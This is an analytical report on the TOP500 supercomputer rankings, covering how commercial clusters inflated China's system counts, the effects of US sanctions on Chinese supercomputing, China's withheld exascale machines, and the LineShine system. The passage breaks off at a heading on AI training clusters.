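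Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, warned in the same slides that "System counts are focused on the low end". To compare computer centres over 25 years, he divided each machine's score by the average score on its list and added up the results for each centre. On the November 2019 list, where the average was 3.3 petaflop/s, this method would give Summit 45 points and the slowest machine about a third of a point. By June 2018 Livermore had accumulated 1,504 points, while the highest-scoring centre outside the United States, in Guangzhou, had 474.

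A country's manufacturers may also supply more listed systems than the country hosts. In November 2019, Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur together had 310 systems on the list, while China hosted 227, so at least 83 of the three companies' systems were outside China. The United Kingdom had 11 entries, fewer than Ireland's 14 or the Netherlands' 15, probably because international companies run large data centres in those two countries.

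### Why the count collapsed

China's count fell because old machines dropped off the bottom of the list while new entries dwindled and then stopped in the years after American sanctions on Chinese supercomputing. TOP500's *Internet Company T FF1* records a typical case, a Lenovo cluster that ranked 317th in June 2019, 415th that November and 463rd the following June. It ranked 500th in November 2020 and then left the list.

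Identical machines drop off the list together. The four Inspur clusters in Beijing were all still listed in June 2024, when the highest ranked 461st, and none was on the next list. TOP500's *Cloud Company* describes another Lenovo cluster in Beijing that fell from 109th in June 2020 to 478th in November 2025, one place below ZZ6. Both had scored 2.65 petaflop/s, so both missed the June 2026 list, where the minimum was 2.66.

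The minimum rose again to 2.86 petaflop/s in November 2026. Only 85 machines on the November 2019 list were that fast, and six of them were Chinese. If all 227 Chinese machines on that list were still running unchanged, 221 would now be too slow to qualify. One would expect the fall to 18 if Chinese owners kept their computers, or replaced them with better ones, and did not report them.

The blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) counts 40 Chinese systems on the November 2025 TOP500 list and argues that the list greatly understates China's real capacity. It wrongly says that China had submitted nothing new since 2016, because many of the Lenovo and Inspur clusters date from 2018 to 2020.

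China had 18 systems on the list in November 2026, two of them newcomers, so at least 24 of the 40 listed a year earlier had left. The newcomers were LineShine and, as ServerNews reported, CTyun HPC, a cloud computing platform that belongs to China Telecom and uses Chinese processors and accelerators. A Chinese telecom company is therefore on the list again, this time under its own name.

### Complaints, and rules that stayed the same

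Trade analysts objected to the commercial clusters at the time. ServeTheHome wrote in 2018 that the list risked becoming a ranking of web-hosting clusters and asked the compilers to stop accepting them. The Next Platform argued that machines at telecom companies and hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, should not be on the list if it was meant to rank machines for simulation and modelling. HPCwire noted in 2019 that most of China's 227 systems were web-scale or cloud machines.

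Some critics had money at stake. Gilad Shainer, who wrote *The TOP500 is Dead, Long Live The TOP500*, was an executive at Mellanox, which made InfiniBand equipment. Every Ethernet cluster on the list reduced InfiniBand's share of the systems. In November 2019, Ethernet linked 52 percent of the listed machines, which supplied 29 percent of the performance, while InfiniBand linked 28 percent, which supplied 40 percent. A reader replied to Shainer that only network suppliers seemed to have a problem, and that the compilers could adjust their criteria to keep such systems out if they wanted to.

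They don't appear to have done so. ServeTheHome was still complaining in November 2022, under the headline that Lenovo had "More Stuffing Than A Turkey". ZZ6 stayed on the list until faster machines displaced it. In 2026 the compilers accepted China Telecom's cloud platform.

A ban would have been hard to write. Since 1993 the list has defined a supercomputer by its speed alone, and some of the commercial machines on it are plainly supercomputers. The oil companies Total and Eni had machines in the top 20 in November 2019. The compilers would have to know what each machine was used for to exclude a web host but admit an oil company, and they rely on owners and manufacturers for their information. The Next Platform conceded that with a voluntary list the organisers "have to take the data they can get".

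The compilers published the performance shares next to the counts and explained in press releases that American systems were larger on average. But the count came first in the headline of the November 2019 release, "China Extends Lead in Number of TOP500 Supercomputers, US Holds on to Performance Advantage".

### How the count reached the public

Newspapers also often led with the count. China Daily's *China extends lead in quantity of Top500 supercomputers* opened by saying that China had "extended its dominance" by number of systems, and gave the performance shares further down. South China Morning Post's *China expands its share of fastest supercomputers* called supercomputers a symbol of technological might, and its full headline mentioned America's advantage in speed. Neither passage mentions that many of the machines were ordinary servers at internet companies.

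Small changes also became news. In June 2019 New Atlas reported that the United States had "gained ground" because its count had risen from 109 to 116. A single large customer with spare servers could have caused that increase of seven.

The count has been just as misleading as China's total has fallen. In announcing the June 2025 list, TOP500 said that Germany, with 43 machines, "continues to close the gap" with China, which had 46. It also reported that China had lost 17 entries in six months and added none. Germany was therefore being compared mainly with China's remaining older machines, since the computers China was then building were not on the list.

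### The case for counting commercial machines

The commercial clusters were real computers, and a nation's computing power includes its companies' servers, whether they run weather models or deliver video. Some of the clusters probably did work close to what supercomputers do now. ServeTheHome found that many of the Inspur entries had Nvidia accelerators and thought those machines might be used for machine learning. Limiting the list to scientific machines would have removed some of the few AI clusters that people outside the companies knew about.

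In June 2018, The Next Platform warned against reading the rise of fast Ethernet as a trend at scientific centres. But it also thought it worth remembering who had invested most in infrastructure and what that hardware could do for big scientific problems "if someone really wanted to". The second point is reasonable for work that splits into independent pieces, but simulations that depend on a fast network would probably run at much less than the half of peak speed that these clusters reached on HPL.

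The argument supports counting commercial machines everywhere, which the TOP500 has never done. ServeTheHome noted that other companies with massive infrastructure did not run LINPACK just to get onto the list. The top hundred machines of November 2019 included one from Facebook, one from Microsoft and none from Google or Amazon, although both already ran some of the world's largest data centres. A list that counts one country's web servers but omits most of another's reflects the sales strategy of three Chinese manufacturers more than it reflects which country had more computers.

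## What did US sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centres do?

American sanctions probably delayed two large Chinese supercomputers, one by a year or two and the other by up to four years. They also pushed Chinese centres to replace Intel and AMD chips with domestic ones. Between 2015 and 2021 the US government put sixteen Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List. China still built some of the world's fastest machines, and one of the listed organisations, the national centre in Shenzhen, now runs the top-ranked LineShine.

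### How the Entity List works

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American technology can't be exported without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations to include. It adds them by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote. The committee can add an organisation without proving wrongdoing if specific facts give it "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk that it will.

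The licence requirement for the Chinese supercomputing organisations covers everything subject to American export regulations, however ordinary, and applies even when the listed organisation is only an intermediary in the sale. Officials usually review applications under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve.

A listing takes effect without public consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that organisations with advance warning could stock up on American goods or set up aliases. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) reports that the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which designed the Tianhe machines, kept buying after its own listing by using an alias and four unlisted addresses.

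The regulations also cover some goods made outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the chip, or a major part of the factory that made it, is the product of certain American software or technology. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied a broad rule of this kind to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including all sixteen from the supercomputing rounds. The bureau reasoned that ordinary export controls would not have worked well because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made abroad.

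### The three rounds

| Round | Organisations added | Stated reason | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Use of American chips in machines "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; two chip companies in Chengdu; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military customers and military modernisation, or ownership links to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
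| April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; a chip design centre in Shanghai; national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Support for the Chinese military, its modernisation or weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The machines in the 2015 notice were Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The notice also added seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates whom the committee linked to the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Those seven faced a presumption of denial, while the machines' owners got milder terms. By 2019, NUDT also faced a presumption of denial.

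In the second round, the committee described Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's development of exascale computers. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research arm of the People's Liberation Army. The case against Higon and the two Chengdu companies was weaker. The committee listed them because it thought Sugon's majority ownership of Higon, and Higon's stakes in the other two, created a risk of future involvement.

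The third notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), gives a single reason for listing all seven organisations and joins its parts with "and/or", so it doesn't show which one was alleged to have done what. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was just as general, saying that supercomputing was vital for developing many, "perhaps almost all", modern weapons and national security systems, as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

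None of the notices includes evidence that an outsider could check. The centres also did plenty of civilian work. In 2015 researchers were using Tianhe-2 to study genetics and simulate airflow around passenger aircraft, but also to study scramjets, which are very high-speed engines with obvious military uses.

### Tianhe-2 and the Matrix-2000

Tianhe-2 got most of its speed from Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. NUDT planned to replace them with the next generation and roughly double the machine's peak of 54.9 petaflop/s. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* gives the end of 2015 as the original date for this upgrade, while TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives 2016.

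The US Commerce Department blocked shipments of Intel chips before it added any of the supercomputing centres to its Entity List. In August 2014 the department told Intel it would need a licence to ship chips for certain supercomputer projects through the Chinese manufacturer Inspur. Intel applied for one, but the department refused, according to a company statement reproduced by WikiChip.

NUDT turned to its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Its 128 cores can each do 16 FP64 operations per cycle at 1.2 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 2.46 teraflop/s. The Intel chip it replaced had a peak of 1.0 teraflop/s, according to *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017). The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, has 35,584 of the new accelerators, which supply about 87 of its 95 petaflop/s. The older Intel processors that NUDT kept supply the rest.

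In September 2017 the upgrade was a quarter complete, and NUDT expected to finish it that November, one to two years later than planned. By November 2019 the machine's HPL score was about 61 petaflop/s, up from 33.9.

Dongarra, who attended the conference where NUDT presented the upgrade, was impressed that NUDT had replaced the Intel chip in about two years and roughly matched Intel's newest Xeon Phi, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017). But NUDT probably had a head start. Its chief designer, Yutong Lu, was already describing the replacement in July 2015, five months after the listing, and The Next Platform reasoned that the chip must have been in development for some time. WikiChip also dates the planning of the Matrix-2000 to before the ban.

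China kept first place on the TOP500 despite the delay, because Sunway TaihuLight, which uses Chinese processors, took over in June 2016. That was only sixteen months after the first sanctions listing, too soon for the sanctions to have prompted the design of a new processor and a machine with more than 40,000 of them.

### Sugon and the AMD licence

Sugon depended instead on licensed American processor designs. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD set up a joint venture with a Chinese holding company, THATIC, and licensed its processor designs for $293 million plus royalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. The resulting chips, sold under the name Hygon, closely resembled AMD's own server processors. Sugon was expected to build one of China's three planned exascale machines with them, according to TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale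 Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*.

The 2019 listing covered THATIC, which appears as an alias of Higon. AMD promised to comply, but it had already stopped sharing new designs. A few weeks before the listing, its chief executive, Lisa Su, told Tom's Hardware that the company was "not discussing any additional technology transfers" (*AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV*, 2019). Sugon's partners were therefore limited to AMD's first-generation Zen design with or without the sanctions. However, Sugon reported that the listing had seriously affected its purchases of American products, according to Asia Times.

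Sugon's exascale machine was supposed to reach two exaflop/s and go to the Shenzhen centre in 2022. In November 2021 David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, reported that it would probably be late. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* describes a substitute plan to pair a new version of the Hygon processor with a Chinese accelerator, but Kahaner doubted that Sugon could complete this plan any time soon.

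No such machine appeared in 2022. Dongarra (2026) writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that LineShine's hardware development began in 2023. The Shenzhen centre therefore seems to have got its two-exaflop/s machine up to four years late and with an entirely different processor. The sanctions may not explain the whole delay, because builders only started on the machine's hall in November 2022, according to Asia Times.

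### Phytium and its Taiwanese suppliers

Phytium designs processors but has no factory of its own. Within about a week of the April 2021 listing, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had stopped taking new orders from it, according to an unnamed source cited by Feng and Pan in *US-China tech war*. Alchip, a Taiwanese company that helped design Phytium's chips, also halted production and shipments. The Taipei Times (2021) reports that Phytium had accounted for about 39 percent of Alchip's revenue the year before.

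Phytium still had a stock of advanced chips but few other places to get more. The Asia Business Daily's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions* notes that even SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, was avoiding Chinese companies on the American blacklist because it feared sanctions itself.

It isn't clear that the law required TSMC to stop, since the broad rule on foreign-made goods did not apply to Phytium until October 2022. But a listing can cut off more trade than it prohibits, because a manufacturer that relies on American technology has good reason to avoid sales that might break the rules. The same caution seems to have affected SMIC.

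The listing came too late to stop Tianhe-3, an exascale machine in Tianjin with Phytium processors and a later version of the Matrix accelerator. Kahaner reported that it was complete by the end of October 2021 and had reached 1.3 exaflop/s on HPL, although China never submitted it to the TOP500. Phytium had presumably received the chips for the machine before April. Losing TSMC was a greater threat to Phytium's future products.

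### Plans and results

The table compares the Chinese plans with what followed. All speeds are theoretical peaks.

| Project | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 upgrade | About 100 petaflop/s with Intel accelerators, by the end of 2015 or in 2016 | 95 petaflop/s with Chinese accelerators, due in November 2017 |
| First exascale machine | 1 exaflop/s in 2019 or 2020 | Two machines, of 1.3 and 1.7 exaflop/s, by October 2021 |
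| Shenzhen machine | 2 exaflop/s with AMD-derived processors in 2022 | 2.7 exaflop/s with a custom Chinese processor, listed in June 2026 |

All three projects were late, but the machines were about as fast as planned or faster. The delay made those speeds less impressive, because computers elsewhere improved in the meantime. In 2022 a peak of two exaflop/s would have beaten that of Frontier, then the leader. LineShine's peak in 2026 is higher than two exaflop/s but slightly below El Capitan's.

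The exascale delay is also hard to blame on the later sanctions. China had already missed its target date when the 2021 listing took effect, and the 2019 listing mainly affected Sugon, which built neither of the two machines. Despite the delay, Tianhe-3 was running about eight months before Frontier joined the TOP500.

### A legal definition of a supercomputer

The October 2022 rules went beyond named organisations and restricted supplies for any supercomputer in China. They define a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32 (32-bit arithmetic), within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the FP64 threshold. Speed at 16 or 8 bits doesn't count, so the definition suits scientific machines better than AI clusters. The thresholds are also fixed, unlike the TOP500's, which rises as technology improves. Suppliers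 need a licence if they know that certain goods will help to design, build, run or repair such a machine, and most applications face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the part of the rules containing this restriction to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

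### Did the sanctions slow China down or speed it up?

The Tianhe-2 upgrade is the best evidence that sanctions caused delay. NUDT had a plan and a supplier, but it lost the supplier and finished late. The Shenzhen machine was delayed longer, but that delay has more possible causes.

Others argue that the sanctions mostly helped Chinese chip designers. The Next Platform wrote in 2015 that people had expected the ban on Intel chips to do little more than speed up the development of Chinese ones, and that this seemed to be happening. Peddie's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* later called LineShine a direct response to American export controls and proof that they had not stopped China.

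This is partly true, but China was already working on its own processors. TaihuLight's were from the same family as those in an older machine at Jinan, and the Matrix-2000 seems to have been in development before NUDT needed it. China also had a policy of using what the computer scientist Depei Qian called "self-controllable" technology in its exascale machines, according to TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*. The sanctions increased demand for domestic chips. NUDT had been content to buy from Intel, and Sugon to build on AMD's designs, until they could no longer rely on either company. The two readings are compatible, since an order for domestic chips can help their designers even if the machine arrives late.

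LineShine is the strongest evidence against lasting damage from the sanctions. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for about two years when hardware development began. The TOP500 announcement names "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as LineShine's builder, and the Entity List gives that name as one of the centre's aliases. In 2023 Asia Times reported warnings that Chinese supercomputers would be expensive to run because sanctions would leave them with older chips that use more power. LineShine does about 85 percent as many HPL operations per watt as El Capitan, so its processor is probably not one of those older chips.

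The machine's dependence on foreign technology is harder to establish. Peddie attributes the processor to Huawei, but Dongarra's report gives neither the manufacturer nor the manufacturing process. If the factory that made the processor relied on imported equipment, as most advanced chip factories do, tighter controls on that equipment could still affect LineShine's successors.

Raimondo's aim, however, was to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons programmes, and a machine with Chinese processors is consistent with that. Limiting speed was never the stated reason for the sanctions. It is less clear whether they slowed the weapons work. Feng and Pan reported in 2021 that experts expected little effect on military technology, perhaps because warheads can be simulated on much slower machines. ASCI Red began simulating American warheads with an HPL score of only about 1 teraflop/s.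 A single Matrix-2000 has a peak more than twice as high, and NUDT had over 35,000 of them.

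## Why did China stop submitting its largest machines, and why did one appear in 2026?

China began holding back its largest machines in about 2019, and by 2024 it had stopped entering new machines of any kind. The most likely reason is that officials expected a high rank to provoke the United States, although the evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources and foreign experts. At least two Chinese machines passed an exaflop/s in the meantime, so the list probably ranked the wrong machine first for some of those years. LineShine, which appeared in June 2026, is the only exascale machine China has submitted.

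### Two withdrawals, about five years apart

insideHPC (2025) dates China's withdrawal from the TOP500 to 2017. That is too early, since Tianhe-2A's new score entered the list in 2018 and Chinese companies went on submitting mid-sized clusters after that. The date may come from 2017 being the last year in which a Chinese machine led the list before LineShine.

The earliest report of China withholding a large machine is from June 2019. Unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* said Chinese decision makers had kept the newest Sugon machines off that month's list to avoid inflaming trade tensions. The sources said these machines were more than 50 percent faster than the best American ones. A machine that fast would have taken first place from Summit, which led the list with 148.6 petaflop/s.

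Three years later a Chinese scientist, also unnamed, said that submissions from research institutions had "halted indefinitely", according to South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Submissions of commercial clusters seem to have stopped later, because TOP500 did not remark until November 2024 that China had added no new machines for the second list in a row. New Chinese entries of every kind had therefore stopped by June 2024.

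China also publishes its own ranking of 100 supercomputers, but it leaves out at least one machine whose peak speed exceeds the combined score of all 100. According to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, the top machine scored 487.94 petaflop/s, enough for fifth place on the TOP500 of November 2024, and all 100 together scored 1.406 exaflop/s.

### What the scientific papers show

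That machine is Sunway OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight. The best evidence for it is *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for scientific work on supercomputers. Google had claimed in 2019 that its quantum processor could do a calculation in 200 seconds that would take the supercomputer Summit 10,000 years. Liu and colleagues did a comparable calculation on OceanLight in 304 seconds.

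The simulation of a larger circuit used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or 41,932,800 cores in total. It ran at 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, 80 percent of the machine's peak of 1.5 exaflop/s. With a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, it reached 4.4 exaflop/s out of a peak of 5.9. The researchers based these speeds on the arithmetic the simulation needed. The processors' own counters gave results 10 to 20 percent higher. A result like this would be hard to fake without a very large machine.

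The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker. In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the ageing of steel in nuclear reactors on both machines. They say Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes, each with an MT-3000 processor that contains both general-purpose and accelerator cores. But their largest run on it used 8,192 nodes, about 7 percent of the machine, so it is little evidence about the rest.

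Even the location of Tianhe-3 is uncertain. The 2021 reports put it in Tianjin. Morgan's *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026) puts it in Guangzhou and describes an expansion in December 2023. The Guangzhou machine is also called Tianhe Xingyi, and the reports may describe two machines of the same family.

### From a paper to an HPL score

Neither paper contains an HPL score, so analysts have to estimate one. They work out the machine's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic, then multiply it by the share of that peak that HPL would probably reach.

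OceanLight's peak speed is fairly certain. Liu and colleagues give 4.7 teraflop/s for a third of a processor, which works out to about 1.5 exaflop/s for the whole machine. That figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, but the processor evidently runs just as fast at 64 bits, where many chips are only half as fast. *New Sunway*, an online compilation of the machine's specifications, lists about 14 teraflop/s per processor at 64 bits, and Han and colleagues also give a 64-bit peak of 1.5 exaflop/s.

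The second step involves more guesswork. HPL reached 74 percent of the peak on TaihuLight, about 61 percent on Tianhe-2A and 80 percent on LineShine. Applied to OceanLight, these shares give 1.11, 0.92 and 1.20 exaflop/s. The quantum simulation's 80 percent is probably close to the upper limit for HPL on OceanLight, because the simulation's pieces ran independently and the program combined them only at the end, while HPL's processors exchange data throughout the run. Morgan's estimate of 1.22 exaflop/s therefore looks slightly high. Data Center Dynamics' 2021 figure of 1.05 is well within the range.

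Even Tianhe-3's peak performance is uncertain. Han and colleagues give 1.6 exaflop/s, but 110,000 nodes at their figure of 11.5 teraflop/s each would total only 1.27 exaflop/s. The 2021 reports gave 1.7, and Morgan gives 2.05 for the expanded machine. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) reports that a prototype reached 80 percent of its peak on LINPACK, but the prototype was less than a hundredth the size of the full machine. Combining the lowest peak with Tianhe-2A's 61 percent gives an HPL score of 0.8 exaflop/s, and combining the highest with the prototype's 80 percent gives 1.6. The estimate for Tianhe-3 could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, compared with about 15 percent for OceanLight.

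### Which first places were wrong?

The table compares the official leaders with the estimates for the two unlisted machines, in exaflop/s. For Tianhe-3, it uses the reported HPL scores of 1.3 in 2021 and 1.57 after the expansion.

| Lists | Official leader | OceanLight | Tianhe-3 | Was the leader really first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun – Nov 2021 | Fugaku, 0.44 | 0.92–1.22 | 1.3 | Almost certainly not |
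| Jun 2022 – Nov 2023 | Frontier, 1.10–1.19 | 0.92–1.22 | 1.3 | Doubtful |
| Jun 2024 | Frontier, 1.21 | 0.92–1.22 | 1.57 | Doubtful |
| Nov 2024 – Nov 2025 | El Capitan, 1.74–1.81 | 0.92–1.22 | 1.57 | Probably |

The TOP500 list was most clearly wrong the last two times it ranked Fugaku first. Even the lowest estimate for OceanLight is more than twice Fugaku's score, and a source told The Next Platform that both Chinese machines had completed their LINPACK runs in March 2021.

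Frontier ranked first on five lists, but whether it was the world's fastest computer at the time depends on Tianhe-3's speed. If the reported scores are right, Frontier was never the fastest. If the node count and speed in Han and colleagues' paper are right, Tianhe-3 was slower than Frontier, and only OceanLight could have been a close rival. According to Asia Financial, Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that China had faster computers than the American machines that led the June list. That claim rests on one expert, although he has better contacts than most outsiders.

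El Capitan's score exceeds every estimate for Tianhe-3. A Chinese machine unknown outside the country could still have been faster, which is a risk with any voluntary list.

### Why the machines stayed off the list

Fear of American sanctions is the most common explanation. The scientist who said in 2022 that submissions had stopped gave "trade frictions" as the reason. Dongarra gave the Wall Street Journal a similar explanation, and insideHPC calls fear of sanctions the consensus theory. No named Chinese official appears in any of these accounts.

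Withholding machines from the list didn't prevent sanctions, however. The United States put Sugon on its Entity List in June 2019, the same month Sugon's new machines were missing from the TOP500. It added Phytium and the Wuxi centre in April 2021, a month after the unpublished LINPACK runs. China also didn't keep OceanLight secret, since Liu and colleagues published its processor count and design in November 2021. American officials could learn more from that paper than from a TOP500 entry.

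The theory makes more sense if the aim was to avoid headlines. When the Earth Simulator and Tianhe-1A took first place, American politicians called for more spending and talked about Sputnik. A technical paper on quantum circuits was unlikely to provoke that reaction. The Next Platform described the Gordon Bell papers as a "soft announce", which let the engineers win recognition from their peers without a public contest.

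Chinese centres may also have wanted to protect their suppliers. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), a Voice of America article, raises the question of whether the machines contained chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. Phytium did depend on TSMC, so this motive could apply to Tianhe-3. It fits OceanLight less well, because Morgan believes the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made its processors. A TOP500 entry doesn't name the factory that made a machine's chips, but reporters would have asked who made the chips in a new top-ranked machine.

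Military secrecy is a weaker explanation. Some of these machines may do weapons work, but nobody can learn about that work from an HPL score, and the American weapons laboratories have submitted their machines for decades. China also submitted Tianhe-2, whose owner openly mentioned security applications.

There is little sign that China simply lost interest in the ranking. In April 2021, The Next Platform's contact at a Chinese centre was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. If the contact was right, the engineers' superiors made the decision not to submit, and the engineers disliked it.

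Some of The Next Platform's other sources suspected that China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months. In early 2021, people in the field expected Frontier to join the list that November, though it didn't appear until seven months after that. This concern can't explain why China withheld Sugon's machines in 2019, but it could have made submitting in 2021 seem even less worth the risk of sanctions.

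### LineShine

The first traces of LineShine were again in scientific papers. *Matrix-PIC* (January 2026) describes experiments on an "LS pilot system" with a processor called the LX2. The Shenzhen centre unveiled the machine in April. PC Gamer reported then that the first phase would have 100 Huawei servers and the second about 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets.

The machine that entered the TOP500 in June scored 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, against a peak of 2.736. Its 13,789,440 cores are spread across 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. At 256 nodes per cabinet, 92 cabinets would hold 23,552 nodes, so the HPL run probably used about 96 percent of the installation.

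The LX2 has 304 Arm cores on two pieces of silicon. The cores are from the same family of designs as Fugaku's, but each has its own matrix unit. Most supercomputers leave matrix arithmetic to separate GPUs, which means moving data between the CPU and the GPU. LineShine's CPUs do the matrix arithmetic themselves, which Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) presents as the machine's main innovation.

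Dongarra puts each processor's FP64 peak at 60.3 teraflop/s, about nine tenths of an H100's. The machine is much weaker at low precision. Its 16-bit peak is about 11 exaflop/s, roughly that of 11,000 H100s, so it would be a modest AI cluster by current standards. Its weakness at low precision also explains why it drops to fourth place on HPL-MxP.

Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside it. The matrix for the HPL run took up 11.3 petabytes, nearly eight times the machine's total fast memory. The software therefore had to keep moving blocks of the matrix in and out of fast memory, but the run still reached 80 percent of the machine's peak speed.

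LineShine drew about 42.2 megawatts during the run. At Dongarra's figure of 690 watts each, the processors would account for about three quarters of that.

LineShine is also used for scientific research. Dongarra counts 14 Gordon Bell submissions that used it in 2026, six of which became finalists for the main prize or its climate counterpart. *CerebroSim* (2026), one of these projects, simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. According to Dongarra, the simulation used 18,432 nodes and ran at 24.4 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of their peak. LineShine reaches a similar share of its peak on HPCG.

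### Who made the processor?

The builders haven't named the company that designed the LX2 or the factory that made it. Morgan writes that the Shenzhen centre designed the LX2 with Huawei, presumably through its chip division, HiSilicon. Tom's Hardware treats Huawei's role as unconfirmed and attributes the claim to Jon Peddie Research.

The circumstantial evidence that LineShine's chip is Huawei's is fairly good. The project's first phase used Huawei servers. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes AI training on LineShine, lists KML, Huawei's mathematical library for its own Arm processors, among the software used. Another company's chip could probably run KML, but the library would be an odd choice for it.

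Which factory made the LX2 is more of a guess. Tom's Hardware suggests by elimination that SMIC made it with a 7-nanometre-class process, since export controls keep Chinese designers from using TSMC's factories or the most advanced chipmaking machines. But the LX2 does 87 gigaflop/s per watt at its FP64 peak, close to the roughly 96 of an H100, which TSMC makes with a newer process. If the LX2 does come from a 7-nanometre-class process, its designers did remarkably well. The gap may be small partly because an H100 uses much of its area for low-precision circuits.

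### Why China submitted it

China had less to lose by submitting LineShine than it had in 2019. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List since 2021 and Huawei since 2019, and the machine didn't depend on American processors. But lower risk can't be the whole reason, because much of this was also true of OceanLight after April 2021, and China never submitted it.

LineShine also had a clear lead of 21 percent over El Capitan, whereas OceanLight would have been roughly level with Frontier by mid-2022. This supports the suspicion that China wanted first place only if it could keep it for a while. That motive doesn't explain why China did not submit Tianhe-3 in June 2024, unless the reported score of 1.57 exaflop/s is too high or officials already expected El Capitan to appear on the list that November.

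Publicity for Chinese chips is another likely motive. People's Daily wrote that the second win "further underscores the leading edge of Chinese supercomputing", and Xinhua called the machine a breakthrough in combining scientific computing with AI. Lu Yutong, its chief designer and the director of the Shenzhen centre, called it "a truly viable solution" for combining the two. Lu had also helped design Tianhe-2, and saw firsthand why a domestic processor mattered when that machine lost its supply of Intel chips.

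Foreign experts were also impressed, but mostly by the design. Dongarra considered LineShine significant because it was "not simply another GPU-based exascale system". Morgan thought it arguably better than OceanLight and Tianhe-3, and it reaches a much higher peak than OceanLight with a third as many cores. Tom's Hardware cautioned that first place on the TOP500 did not mean LineShine led in AI.

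### A partial return

In November 2026 LineShine kept first place, and TOP500 (2026) noted that "no other big system from China was reported". The other Chinese newcomer was China Telecom's cloud machine, CTyun HPC, which combines Hygon processors with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX. The Hygon processors descend from the AMD designs that Sugon's partners licensed. According to ServerNews, Hygon chips had last entered the list in November 2018, seven months before the United States sanctioned the companies behind them.

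OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the TOP500. So is a newer machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. The researchers who trained AI models on LineShine also used this machine, and they describe it as an exascale system with 5,632 nodes and eight accelerators per node, but they don't give its location or its 64-bit speed. The Associated Press therefore described the five exascale machines on the June list as the only "publicly verified" ones.

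Submitting the old machines now wouldn't correct the earlier lists. Dongarra complained in 2022 that the missing Chinese machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys" (Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). A chart of Chinese computing based on the TOP500 will show the country's fastest machine jumping from 93 petaflop/s to 2,198 in June 2026, although China had probably passed 1,000 five years earlier.

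## Why are most AI training clusters missing from the TOP500?

Most owners of AI clusters don't submit them because a place on the TOP500 would win them few customers, so even a small cost or risk puts them off. China withdrew from the list, but Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, writes that AI and hyperscale providers "really never started submitting". The newest AI chips would also score poorly, because chipmakers have removed most of their 64-bit hardware. That doesn't explain why the clusters of 2023 and 2024 are missing, since the largest would easily have taken first place.

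### A score for Colossus

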